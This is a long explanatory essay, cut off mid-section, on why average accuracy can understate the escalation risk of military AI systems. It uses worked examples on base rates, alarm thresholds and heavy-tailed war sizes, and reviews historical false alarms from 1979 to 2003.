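# Average Accuracy and Rare Errors: Which Measure of AI Reliability Bears on the Risk of Escalation

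## How a machine's misjudgment can lead to conflict, and how accuracy is measured

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift warning data, write intelligence reports, propose targets and advise commanders. Most of the newer tools are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules. Developers and buyers usually judge a learned system by its average accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right, with each case counting equally. Critics argue that the danger of escalation, meaning the start or widening of an armed conflict, depends on rare, severe misjudgments that barely affect the average. Others reply that a more accurate system will also make fewer dangerous mistakes, and that the people it assists make mistakes too.

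### What the systems do

Automation in nuclear early warning is decades old. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American systems that detect and track possible missile launches semi-automatically and leave the interpretation to human operators. Machine learning is now entering this work. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants a broader AI system that can make sense of confusing missile-defence data. According to *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the project, the system should merge radar, satellite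 and intelligence data and issue alerts with a confidence level within five seconds of new data arriving.

Outside early warning, most activity concerns decision-support systems, which analyse information and make recommendations but do not fire weapons. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the proposed uses into awareness (mapping friendly and enemy forces, spotting odd ship movements), planning (choosing artillery targets and matching weapons to them) and prediction (early warning of preparations for war). Many commercial products combine all three. The US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran, and Agahi reports that this greatly shortened the targeting process. A newer tool is meant to give commanders new options even faster, as the title of *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders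 new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) indicates. However, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) found that early results in some US military uses had not matched the hype.

American policy has treated decision-support software as safer than autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that the Pentagon's main rule on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, generates targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to the presumption that such software preserves human judgment because a person still authorises the use of force. They think the presumption is wrong, and following a single error through the chain helps explain why.

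### From a wrong output to a use of force

The memo describes a hypothetical case in which everything works. Analysts ask a decision-support system for targets. It combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts about unusual troop movements, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and requests strike options. When new intelligence suggests the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in position, and the revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians.

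Suppose that the concealed vehicles belong to a neutral neighbour's army. The system mislabels them in an image, and the label gains some credibility from appearing in the report beside genuine intercepts. By the time a person exercises judgment, they are deciding whether to strike now or risk losing the target, and nobody is asking whose vehicles these are. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe this effect when they write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The strike goes ahead, and the neighbour's government sees a deliberate attack on its soldiers, with no way of observing the software error behind it.

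A person can break this chain at any point before the action. A near miss is an error that could have led to the use of force but that someone stopped in time. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes one involving a Chinese ship. People disagree about how dependable this human check is. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Part of the worry is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice over one's own judgment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in a Texas National Security Review roundtable, cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which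 people monitored a system with or without an automated aid. Those with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than those with none. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when other, fully valid indicators contradicted it.

A correct output can also lead to escalation. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) imagine an AI system that correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official who takes the movement for possible preparation for an attack. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from deciding whether the launch is a threat, which requires political and military context.

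This can lead to two kinds of unwanted escalation. Inadvertent escalation results from a deliberate act when someone misjudges its effect on the other side, as when the commander meant to strike those vehicles but did not expect to bring a new country into the war. Accidental escalation results from an act that no responsible leader intended, such as an armed drone crossing a border because its navigation failed. A policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) links each kind to a different failure. Bad information from a poorly trained or insecure system can lead to inadvertent escalation. Attacks that use AI, or that interfere with an opponent's AI, can set off unforeseen failures and lead to accidental escalation. The brief also describes a route to deliberate escalation. A state that discovers a compromise in its own AI may doubt that its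 key forces will work or survive, and strike first if war looks imminent, even if the system has never produced a wrong answer.

### What an accuracy figure counts

A learned system at a hypothetical radar station sorts 1,000 tracks in a day into "missile" and "not a missile". Two of the tracks are missiles. The system reports five tracks as missiles, but only one of them is. It has made four false alarms (reports of a threat that is not there) and one miss (a failure to report a real threat). It sorted the other 995 tracks correctly, so its average accuracy is 99.5 per cent.

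The base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing being looked for is present, is two in a thousand. A system that never reported anything would therefore be 99.8 per cent accurate.

An error's severity is the harm it does if nobody catches it. If three of the false alarms involve birds that appear to be heading out to sea, and the fourth involves an airliner that appears to be a missile heading for the capital, the fourth is far more severe, but each lowers average accuracy by the same tenth of a percentage point.

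The accuracy figure also depends on what counts as one case. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives the example of an inspection system that is right on 95 per cent of images. If a large item takes 30 images to cover, and an error on any one of them makes the verdict on the item wrong, the same system has a 78.5 per cent chance of giving a wrong verdict, assuming the errors are independent.

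A system's error rate depends on its input distribution, which is the mix of situations it meets and how often each occurs. The station's mix might be 900 airliners, 90 flocks of birds, eight balloons and two missiles. The same software could have quite a different error rate under a migration route, where birds outnumber airliners. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training or testing and those in use. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model that learned from Houston would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to showing that AI is safe to use in nuclear decisions.

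Some errors are induced, meaning that someone causes them deliberately by changing what the system sees, for instance by broadcasting false position signals so that a ferry looks like a warship. A test on ordinary traffic cannot measure how often these errors will happen, because that depends on how hard an opponent tries to cause them.

An operator could use confidence levels to decide which alerts to double-check, but the levels need both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate: of 100 alerts marked "90 per cent", about 90 should be right. Discrimination means that confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A system that marks every alert "90 per cent" and is right nine times in ten has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the operator can't tell from the confidence levels which alerts are wrong. Adding a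 second system does not always help, because several systems or checks can fail on the same case for the same reason, which is called a shared failure. For example, if an image classifier and a report-writing program both rely on the same outdated map, they can make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

Discussions of these problems often refer to "the tail", which may mean rare situations or severe consequences. One can occur without the other, as in the radar station example.

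| | Mild if nobody catches it | Severe if nobody catches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common situation | The system labels an airliner a cargo plane | The system labels an airliner an incoming missile |
| Rare situation | The system labels a racing balloon a weather balloon | The system labels a research rocket an incoming missile |

A tail error is an error that is rare and severe. Either entry in the right-hand column can qualify, because errors about airliners may be rare even though airliners are common. Collecting more examples of unusual objects may well fix the error about the research rocket, but it does little to stop the system from misreading one airliner in a million for no obvious reason.

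### The case against relying on averages

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr argue that a learned system good enough for people to adopt will tend to do very well on average and on typical inputs, but can still be wrong with high confidence in a given case. Training fits a mathematical function to a finite set of examples, much like drawing a curve through points on a graph. Where the points are close together, the curve is probably about right. In a wide gap between two points, the curve could take almost any value, and nothing in the value it gives shows that it is a guess.

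They add that a machine's mistakes will differ from human ones. In their example, someone tells a language model that a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", cannot operate on the boy, and asks how the two are related. The model answers that the surgeon is the boy's mother. That is the answer to a well-known riddle with nearly the same wording, and the model followed the familiar pattern instead of what the question plainly stated. In their hypothetical military case, a system ranks a site as a likely target because it resembles hostile sites from earlier wars, but the same pattern now belongs to a civilian supply operation that began after the training data were collected. They conclude that accuracy in testing is not enough to show that a system can be trusted in use.

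A machine that is as accurate as an analyst is not necessarily as safe, because it makes different kinds of errors, and colleagues and procedures have adapted to the mistakes that analysts make. This difference does not make the machine's errors more severe, and we cannot infer from it whether they become rarer as systems improve.

In the dilemma the CSET brief describes, leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy, but relying on it creates new uncertainty about when it will fail and with what consequences. Techniques that make a system more robust tend to reduce its performance in other respects, and fixing one problem may worsen another. Rajan and Badman (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, raise similar concerns about AI-powered weapons, including unanticipated escalation and poor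 reliability in unfamiliar environments.

Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a nuclear strike that would end a ground war with Iran. Among participants who saw only one option, 31.6 per cent supported a strike that would kill 100,000 people and 27.6 per cent supported one that would kill 2 million. When participants then saw both options side by side, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for some nuclear strike rose to 40 per cent. Every participant had explicit casualty estimates, so false information cannot explain the pattern. The participants were members of the public, and presidents and generals in a real crisis may behave differently. If the result carries over at all, it is evidence that accuracy alone, even in rare and severe judgments, is not a sufficient safeguard.

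### The case for better systems

On the opposing view, a system that misreads situations less often gives leaders fewer occasions for a mistaken war, because somebody has to misread a situation before anyone can act on the misreading. In early warning, AI may even reduce the severe errors that most concern the critics. Agahi notes that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and could recognise when a warning comes from a faulty sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so software that catches them would remove severe errors directly, whatever its effect on average accuracy.

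*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives further reasons. Faster recognition of a launch gives leaders more time to think, which should reduce the pressure to act on a false warning. AI should also be compared with human beings, who already make errors that cost lives when they are tired, angry or undertrained. Militaries want weapons that work, which gives them an incentive to avoid systems with large safety flaws. Leaders want to keep control over escalation, so they have a strong reason not to hand it to a machine they cannot fully test. On this argument, awareness of AI's faults helps protect against them. Difficulty in validating AI for critical systems is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to nuclear decisions.

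Caution also carries a risk, because officers who distrust a system that has become reliable may ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm.

The article only partly supports this view. It suggests that both camps may be right at different times, with users first trusting a new technology too much, then too little, and only with experience about as much as it deserves. The first stage is the most dangerous. States that doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack may also accept risks with AI that more secure states would refuse. The article finds no empirical evidence that could settle the disagreement for nuclear systems, because militaries have only begun to integrate AI into them. But researchers don't need to wait for a crisis to study the narrower question of whether severe errors become rarer along with ordinary ones as systems improve.

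## When a better average means fewer dangerous errors, and when it does not

A more accurate system makes fewer errors in total, but whether it makes fewer dangerous errors depends on which errors disappear.

### Expected harm

Engineers often measure risk as an expected value. For a single scenario, as the online textbook page TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains, that means multiplying the probability of the event by the damage it does. With several scenarios, the products add up. A learned system can err in many kinds of situation, so:

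Expected harm = the sum, over all kinds of situation, of frequency × error rate × severity

Frequency is the number of cases of each kind that the system meets in a given period, such as a year. The error rate and the severity are averages for that kind. (If colleagues catch nine in ten errors of some kind, that kind contributes only a tenth as much.)

The same sum gives the overall error rate if it uses each kind's share of all cases instead of its number and leaves out severity. Average accuracy is 100 per cent minus that rate. It therefore counts all errors equally, as at the radar station, and common situations outweigh rare ones. If one case in 10,000 is a crisis, a system that gets every crisis case wrong loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy.

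### Two ways to reach 99.9 per cent

A hypothetical system handles 1,000,000 cases a year, 100 of which come from situations resembling a crisis. It errs on 1 per cent of routine cases and 5 per cent of crisis cases. Its owners can replace it with System A or System B, which both err on 0.1 per cent of routine cases. System A errs on 8 per cent of crisis cases, perhaps because its developers trained it almost entirely on peacetime data, while System B errs on 0.5 per cent.

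| | Old system | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine errors a year | 9,999 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Crisis errors a year | 5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Average accuracy | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Systems A and B have the same average accuracy to one decimal place, but A makes sixteen times as many errors in crises. A buyer who saw only the accuracy figures would think that A errs a tenth as often as the old system, even though A errs more often than the old system in a crisis. A could get all 100 crisis cases wrong and still score 99.9 per cent after rounding.

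Compared with the old system, A avoids about 9,000 routine errors but adds three crisis errors. It is more dangerous overall if a crisis error does, on average, more than about 3,000 times as much harm as a routine one. If a routine error takes up five minutes of an analyst's time, 3,000 of them take up 250 hours. A crisis error that leads to a mistaken strike does far more harm than that, though many crisis errors may have no consequences.

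System B is the optimistic case, in which the error rate falls to a tenth of the old one in every kind of situation. Every product in the sum therefore falls tenfold, and so does expected harm, no matter how severe a crisis error is or how rare crises are. It is reasonable to hope for this, since some improvements help everywhere. For example, a sharper sensor gives a better picture of an airliner both on a quiet day and near a war zone.

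A better average means fewer dangerous errors only if the improvement reaches the situations in which errors do the most harm. A new system lowers expected harm if the errors it avoids, weighted by severity, outweigh the errors it adds. If its error rate falls in every kind of situation and nothing else changes, it is safer, even if the rate falls more in some situations than in others. Suppose that a third replacement cut routine errors tenfold but crisis errors only from 5 per cent to 4 per cent. Its average accuracy would greatly exaggerate the gain in safety, but the system would still be safer. Slow progress on crisis cases therefore does not by itself make a newer system more dangerous than an older one. For that to happen, crisis errors must become more common or some other contributor to expected harm must get worse.

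Staff could catch a smaller share of errors when they trust a system more. If they catch nine in ten of the old system's five crisis errors a year, half an error a year gets through. If they trust System B so completely that they catch none of its errors, half an error a year still gets through, despite the tenfold improvement. The automation-bias experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick makes some loss of vigilance plausible, though a total loss would be an extreme case.

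An obvious remedy is to include severity in the score. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) are usually measured by mean success rate, which does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from deleting files. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) identifies a similar problem in tests of language models, and finds that models with matched accuracy can differ in the share of their errors that are severe. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a safety rule by the average severity of its violations, and subtracting the result from one. They keep this score out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes catastrophe in the remaining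 1 per cent.

However, their severity scale has only three values (0.25, 0.5 and 1), so the worst violation counts four times as much as the mildest. If a crisis error counted only four times as much as a routine one, System A would appear nearly ten times safer than the old system. A severity score helps only if its grades differ by roughly as much as the actual harms do.

### Many decisions, few errors

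A very low error rate can still produce errors if a system makes enough decisions. If each decision independently has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one error in a million decisions is 63 per cent.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures to show why rare harmful outputs matter. A language model queried a million times a day would produce an average of one harmful output a day. About 37 per cent of days would have none, another 37 per cent would have exactly one, and the rest would have more. The average number of errors, n × p, closely approximates the chance of at least one only when that average is well below one. At 10,000 decisions, for example, the average is 0.01 and the chance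 is about 1 per cent. These calculations assume that errors are independent. Errors with a common cause tend to occur together, which leaves more days with none and more with several.

If a new system errs a tenth as often but its owners use it for ten times as many decisions of the same kind, the expected number of errors stays the same.

For the 100 crisis cases, the formula gives the old system a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one error in a year, and System A a 99.98 per cent chance. If a single crisis error were enough to start a war, the two systems would be almost equally dangerous. System B has a 39 per cent chance, which is much lower but still worrying. In practice, most of the protection would have to come from people and procedures that stop an error before anyone acts on it.

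### Why most alarms can be false

Those people need to know how far to believe an alarm, and an accuracy figure is also a poor guide to that. Suppose an early-warning system observes 10,000 harmless events a year and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 of them. Suppose also that the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000 and that the system would detect 99 per cent of attacks. It would average one false alarm and 0.00099 true alarms a year. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, even though the system is right in 99.99 per cent of cases.

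The 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true probability of an attack. The number of harmless events is more realistic. According to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, American missile-warning satellites supply data on thousands of non-missile events a year, including fires, explosions and plane crashes.

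Perfect detection would barely change the result, because real attacks are so rare. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would make about one alarm in a hundred real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the same problem for software that watches computer networks for intruders. A network produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If the software flags all 20 and also flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2 per cent are. Lowering the detection rate from 100 to 70 per cent matters much less, since 58 per cent of alarms are still real at the lower false-alarm rate. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system, and that a security officer who received mostly false alarms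 would soon learn to ignore them all.

Screening more cases can make this worse. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that if the number of cases screened grows while the number of real targets stays the same, the chance that a flagged case is a real target falls towards zero. AI makes it easier to screen more ships, vehicles and phone calls, but a military that does this needs a lower false-alarm rate to keep its alarms as believable as before.

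The early-warning record is at least consistent with a very low base rate of real attacks. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences that American command posts held to evaluate warning data between January 1979 and June 1980. There were 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four cases went on to the next level of review, and none was an attack, so officers who treated each new alarm as probably false were reasoning correctly.

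Suppose that a crisis raises the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, while the system's error rates stay the same. About one alarm in eleven is now real, although average accuracy is still 99.99 per cent. An officer would be right to take any alarm far more seriously than before, which is also why a false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis.

### False alarms, misses and the threshold

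Engineers can nearly always reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. A detector typically computes a score for each event and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold removes some false alarms but also some true ones. Axelsson describes the two extremes, where software that flags everything has no misses and software that flags nothing has no false alarms. Every other setting lies between these points on a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A better detector has fewer false alarms for the same number of misses, but somebody still has to choose a point on its curve.

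Hart and Goldwater found that the American warning system faced this choice. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming operators with irrelevant readings, and the senators called the balance "a continuing problem".

Designers can change how many launches a detector misses and how many false alarms it raises without changing its average accuracy. Suppose that engineers test a detector on 10,000 harmless events and 100 launches. At a low threshold, it misses one launch and raises 49 false alarms. At a high threshold, it misses 41 launches and raises nine false alarms. It makes 50 errors at either setting, so its average accuracy is 99.5 per cent. But the low threshold alerts commanders to 40 more launches and gives them 40 more reasons to fear an attack that is not happening.

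The right threshold for raising an alarm depends on how much harm each type of error does. If a false alarm does harm F and a miss does harm M, raising an alarm lowers expected harm whenever the probability of a real threat is above F ÷ (F + M). Average accuracy counts both errors equally, so a system designed to maximise it should raise an alarm only when a threat is more likely than not. In the early-warning example, an event that triggers an alarm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an attack, so the most accurate policy would be never to raise the alarm. A government that keeps the system running is implicitly judging that a miss would be at least a thousand times worse than a false alarm. That judgement may be sensible if an alarm only starts a conference, but it is much harder to defend if an alarm could lead quickly to a launch.

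How readily a language model answers a question instead of declining is a comparable setting. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, answering 24 per cent of the questions correctly against 22 per cent for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered 75 per cent of the questions wrongly, against 26 per cent for the newer model, which declined to answer about half of them. An analyst can look elsewhere if a model declines to answer, but may put a wrong answer in a report.

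The setting explains only part of the difference. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46 per cent right and o4-mini got 24 per cent, so the newer model was also better at selecting questions it could answer.

Among current models, the most accurate is still not always the most cautious. *All evaluations*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model on the firm's test of factual knowledge, at 79 per cent. The hallucination rate reflects how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, and LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is third at 8 per cent.

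### When the worst cases dominate

So far, severity has been a single number for each kind of situation. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, an influential paper in risk analysis, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to summarising risk this way, because multiplying probability by consequence equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They thought these were "clearly not the same thing at all". They defined risk as a full list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence. An analyst can use this list to draw a risk curve, which shows the probability of harm at or above each level.

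The old system makes about 10,000 errors a year, five of them crisis errors, while System A makes about 1,000, eight of them crisis errors. Their curves therefore cross, so neither system is safer at every level of severity. Any single score that ranks them depends on a judgment about how much worse the severe errors are.

That judgment is especially difficult for errors that could start a war, because the size of wars has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but so large that they dominate the total. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives the median size of a war between states since 1823 as 7,900 battle deaths. The Second World War caused 16.6 million, more than 2,000 times as many.

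*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested whether the sizes of 95 interstate wars follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α. The power law fit well for wars with at least 7,061 deaths, with α about 1.53. This implies that wars above any given size in this range are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that size. Because size grows faster than probability falls, each tenfold increase in size adds about three times as much to the expected death toll as the one before.

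For any exponent of 2 or less, the mean of a power law is infinite, so the average of the recorded cases never settles on a stable value, however many are recorded. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights follow a power law with their actual average of about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured people in random order would see long runs of tiny people and occasionally a giant who changed the average completely.

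The true mean of war deaths must be finite, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used this limit to estimate it. They collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, scaled the deaths to today's world population, and fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the largest. They then capped the curve at the size of the world population and calculated its mean, which was about two to three times the average of the recorded conflicts, depending on which conflicts they included. Because this method extends the curve to wars larger than any in history, the finding that the true mean is higher is more reliable than the exact multiple. An average of past cases will usually be too low if the worst possible case has not happened yet.

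These figures describe wars, and most machine errors don't start one. But if an error does start a war, the same uncertainty applies. Clauset and colleagues looked at yearly deaths in conflicts between 1946 and 2008 and found that large wars become large mainly through escalation. Except in large civil wars, which tended to calm down, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise in deaths from one year to the next was about as likely as an equally large fall. The same mistaken strike could therefore lead to a brief skirmish or a very large war, and it would be hard to tell which from the error itself.

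Even a small chance of war can outweigh many routine errors. If only one crisis error in 10,000 led to a war of the median size, each crisis error would cause 0.8 deaths on average. The mean war is far larger than the median one, so the expected number of deaths would be higher. System A saves 250 hours of analysts' time for each extra crisis error, which looks small by comparison.

Heavy tails make expected harm very hard to estimate, but it is still possible to compare two systems. If crisis errors are equally severe whichever system makes them, and account for nearly all the harm, then halving their number roughly halves the expected harm, whatever its size. This helps the optimist, who can show that one system is safer than another without predicting the death toll of a future war, but who must still show that it makes fewer errors in a crisis.

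### What arithmetic cannot settle

The crisis error rates of 8 per cent for System A and 0.5 per cent for System B are invented. The arithmetic shows that average accuracy can rise while dangerous errors become more common, but not that this happens in real systems or is even likely to.

If developers train a system to minimise its average error on the million cases above, the crisis cases carry one ten-thousandth of the weight, and any improvement on them is largely a by-product of improvement on the rest. Developers who know this can give crisis cases more weight or collect more of them. Even the by-product may be large, because routine and crisis cases have much in common. A system that has become ten times better at recognising aircraft has probably become at least somewhat better at recognising them in a crisis. The critics need a reason to think that crisis errors will not fall along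 with routine ones, such as crises producing situations unlike anything in the training data.

Nobody will have thought to list some of those situations. Kaplan and Garrick faced a similar complaint, that safety studies of nuclear reactors could cover only the accidents engineers had imagined. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the available evidence, including that nothing in it had happened yet. The sum for expected harm can include such a category, but a test cannot measure an error rate for it.

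For the situations people can list, the remedy is to measure crisis errors separately, but this takes more data than people might expect. Suppose testers ran the old system and System A on 100 crisis cases each and counted five errors for the old system and eight for System A. If both systems had a true error rate of 5 per cent, their error counts would still differ by three or more in about four such tests out of ten. To distinguish 5 per cent from 8 per cent with reasonable confidence, the testers would need about 1,000 crisis cases for each system, which is as many as the imaginary system meets in ten years.

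## What recorded false alarms and near misses show

Nobody can test a warning system in a thousand real crises, so much of the evidence about severe errors comes from inquiries into single cases. Five well-known cases span almost half a century, and only the most recent involved a machine-learning system. The older cases are still relevant to AI because the errors tested safeguards that armed forces rely on today, chiefly an operator who can question the output and a second source that can contradict it.

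### 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, showed a mass launch of Soviet missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

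Newspapers reported that someone had caused the false alarm by mistakenly loading a training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the same explanation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the head of the Air Force that testers could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

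Testing how well the system recognised missiles would not have revealed the fault, because the data did describe missiles but came from the wrong source. NORAD officials had recognised the problem and asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later judged the failure preventable. By the time GAO published *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD had built a test facility away from the live system.

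The alert ended because the radar sites detected no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough to allow some scepticism from the beginning. NORAD's briefers also told Senator Gary Hart that officers saw "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the outset. That is hard to reconcile with a separate National Security Archive posting, according to which, eight minutes after NORAD's screens showed 1,400 missiles, it concluded that an attack was under way.

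Robert Gates, a future defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that a false warning nearly reached President Carter. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone one night that about 250 missiles were on their way, and then that the number was 2,200. One minute before he meant to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980, when a NORAD computer sent out another false warning. That computer's routine messages reported "000" missiles launched, and a faulty chip apparently changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to isolate the cause, the error recurred, and the bomber force reacted again. The suspected chip did not fail in later tests,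 but a chip with this kind of intermittent fault can pass many tests.

### 1983: sunlight and five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. No official Soviet inquiry is public, so the story rests mainly on the accounts of Petrov and of Yuri Votintsev, the general then in charge of Soviet missile defence, who described it in the 1990s.

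The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like rocket exhaust to the satellite's sensors. Soviet engineers knew about the problem and had chosen the satellites' orbits partly to avoid it. The alarm required an unusual alignment of satellite, sun and cloud near the autumn equinox, so a test on ordinary days would probably have missed it. A test covering every season might have caught it, but the system was new.

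Petrov had no proof that the alarm was false, and he later put the odds that it was at about even. He told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", and that he did not expect anyone to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

The alarm came at a bad time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. Documents in another National Security Archive collection, however, contain conflicting accounts of how much Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, doubts that everything depended on Petrov, since Soviet leaders would probably have waited for further evidence before launching.

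### 1988: Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain ordered two missiles fired at it, and all 290 people aboard died.

The Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's recollections with the ship's recorded data. The airliner had been climbing inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code, and the ship's Aegis combat system had tracked it correctly. One operator reported a military code, possibly because his equipment was still set to the range of the airport and picked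 up an aircraft on the ground there. Others reported that the airliner was descending. The investigators thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part.

Aegis tracked accurately on the day, so it would have passed a test of tracking accuracy. A test of the whole crew, with a gun battle under way and an ambiguous aircraft approaching, would have been more likely to reveal the problem. It might also have exposed a weakness in the displays. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read successive figures from a small display to tell whether the plane was climbing.

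Several checks failed. The Vincennes sent warnings by radio, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Someone in the control room suggested it might be a commercial flight. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and judged it was no threat. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

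This error killed far more people than the other four combined, yet it did not widen the war. Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution about two weeks later.

### 2003: Patriot batteries and allied aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

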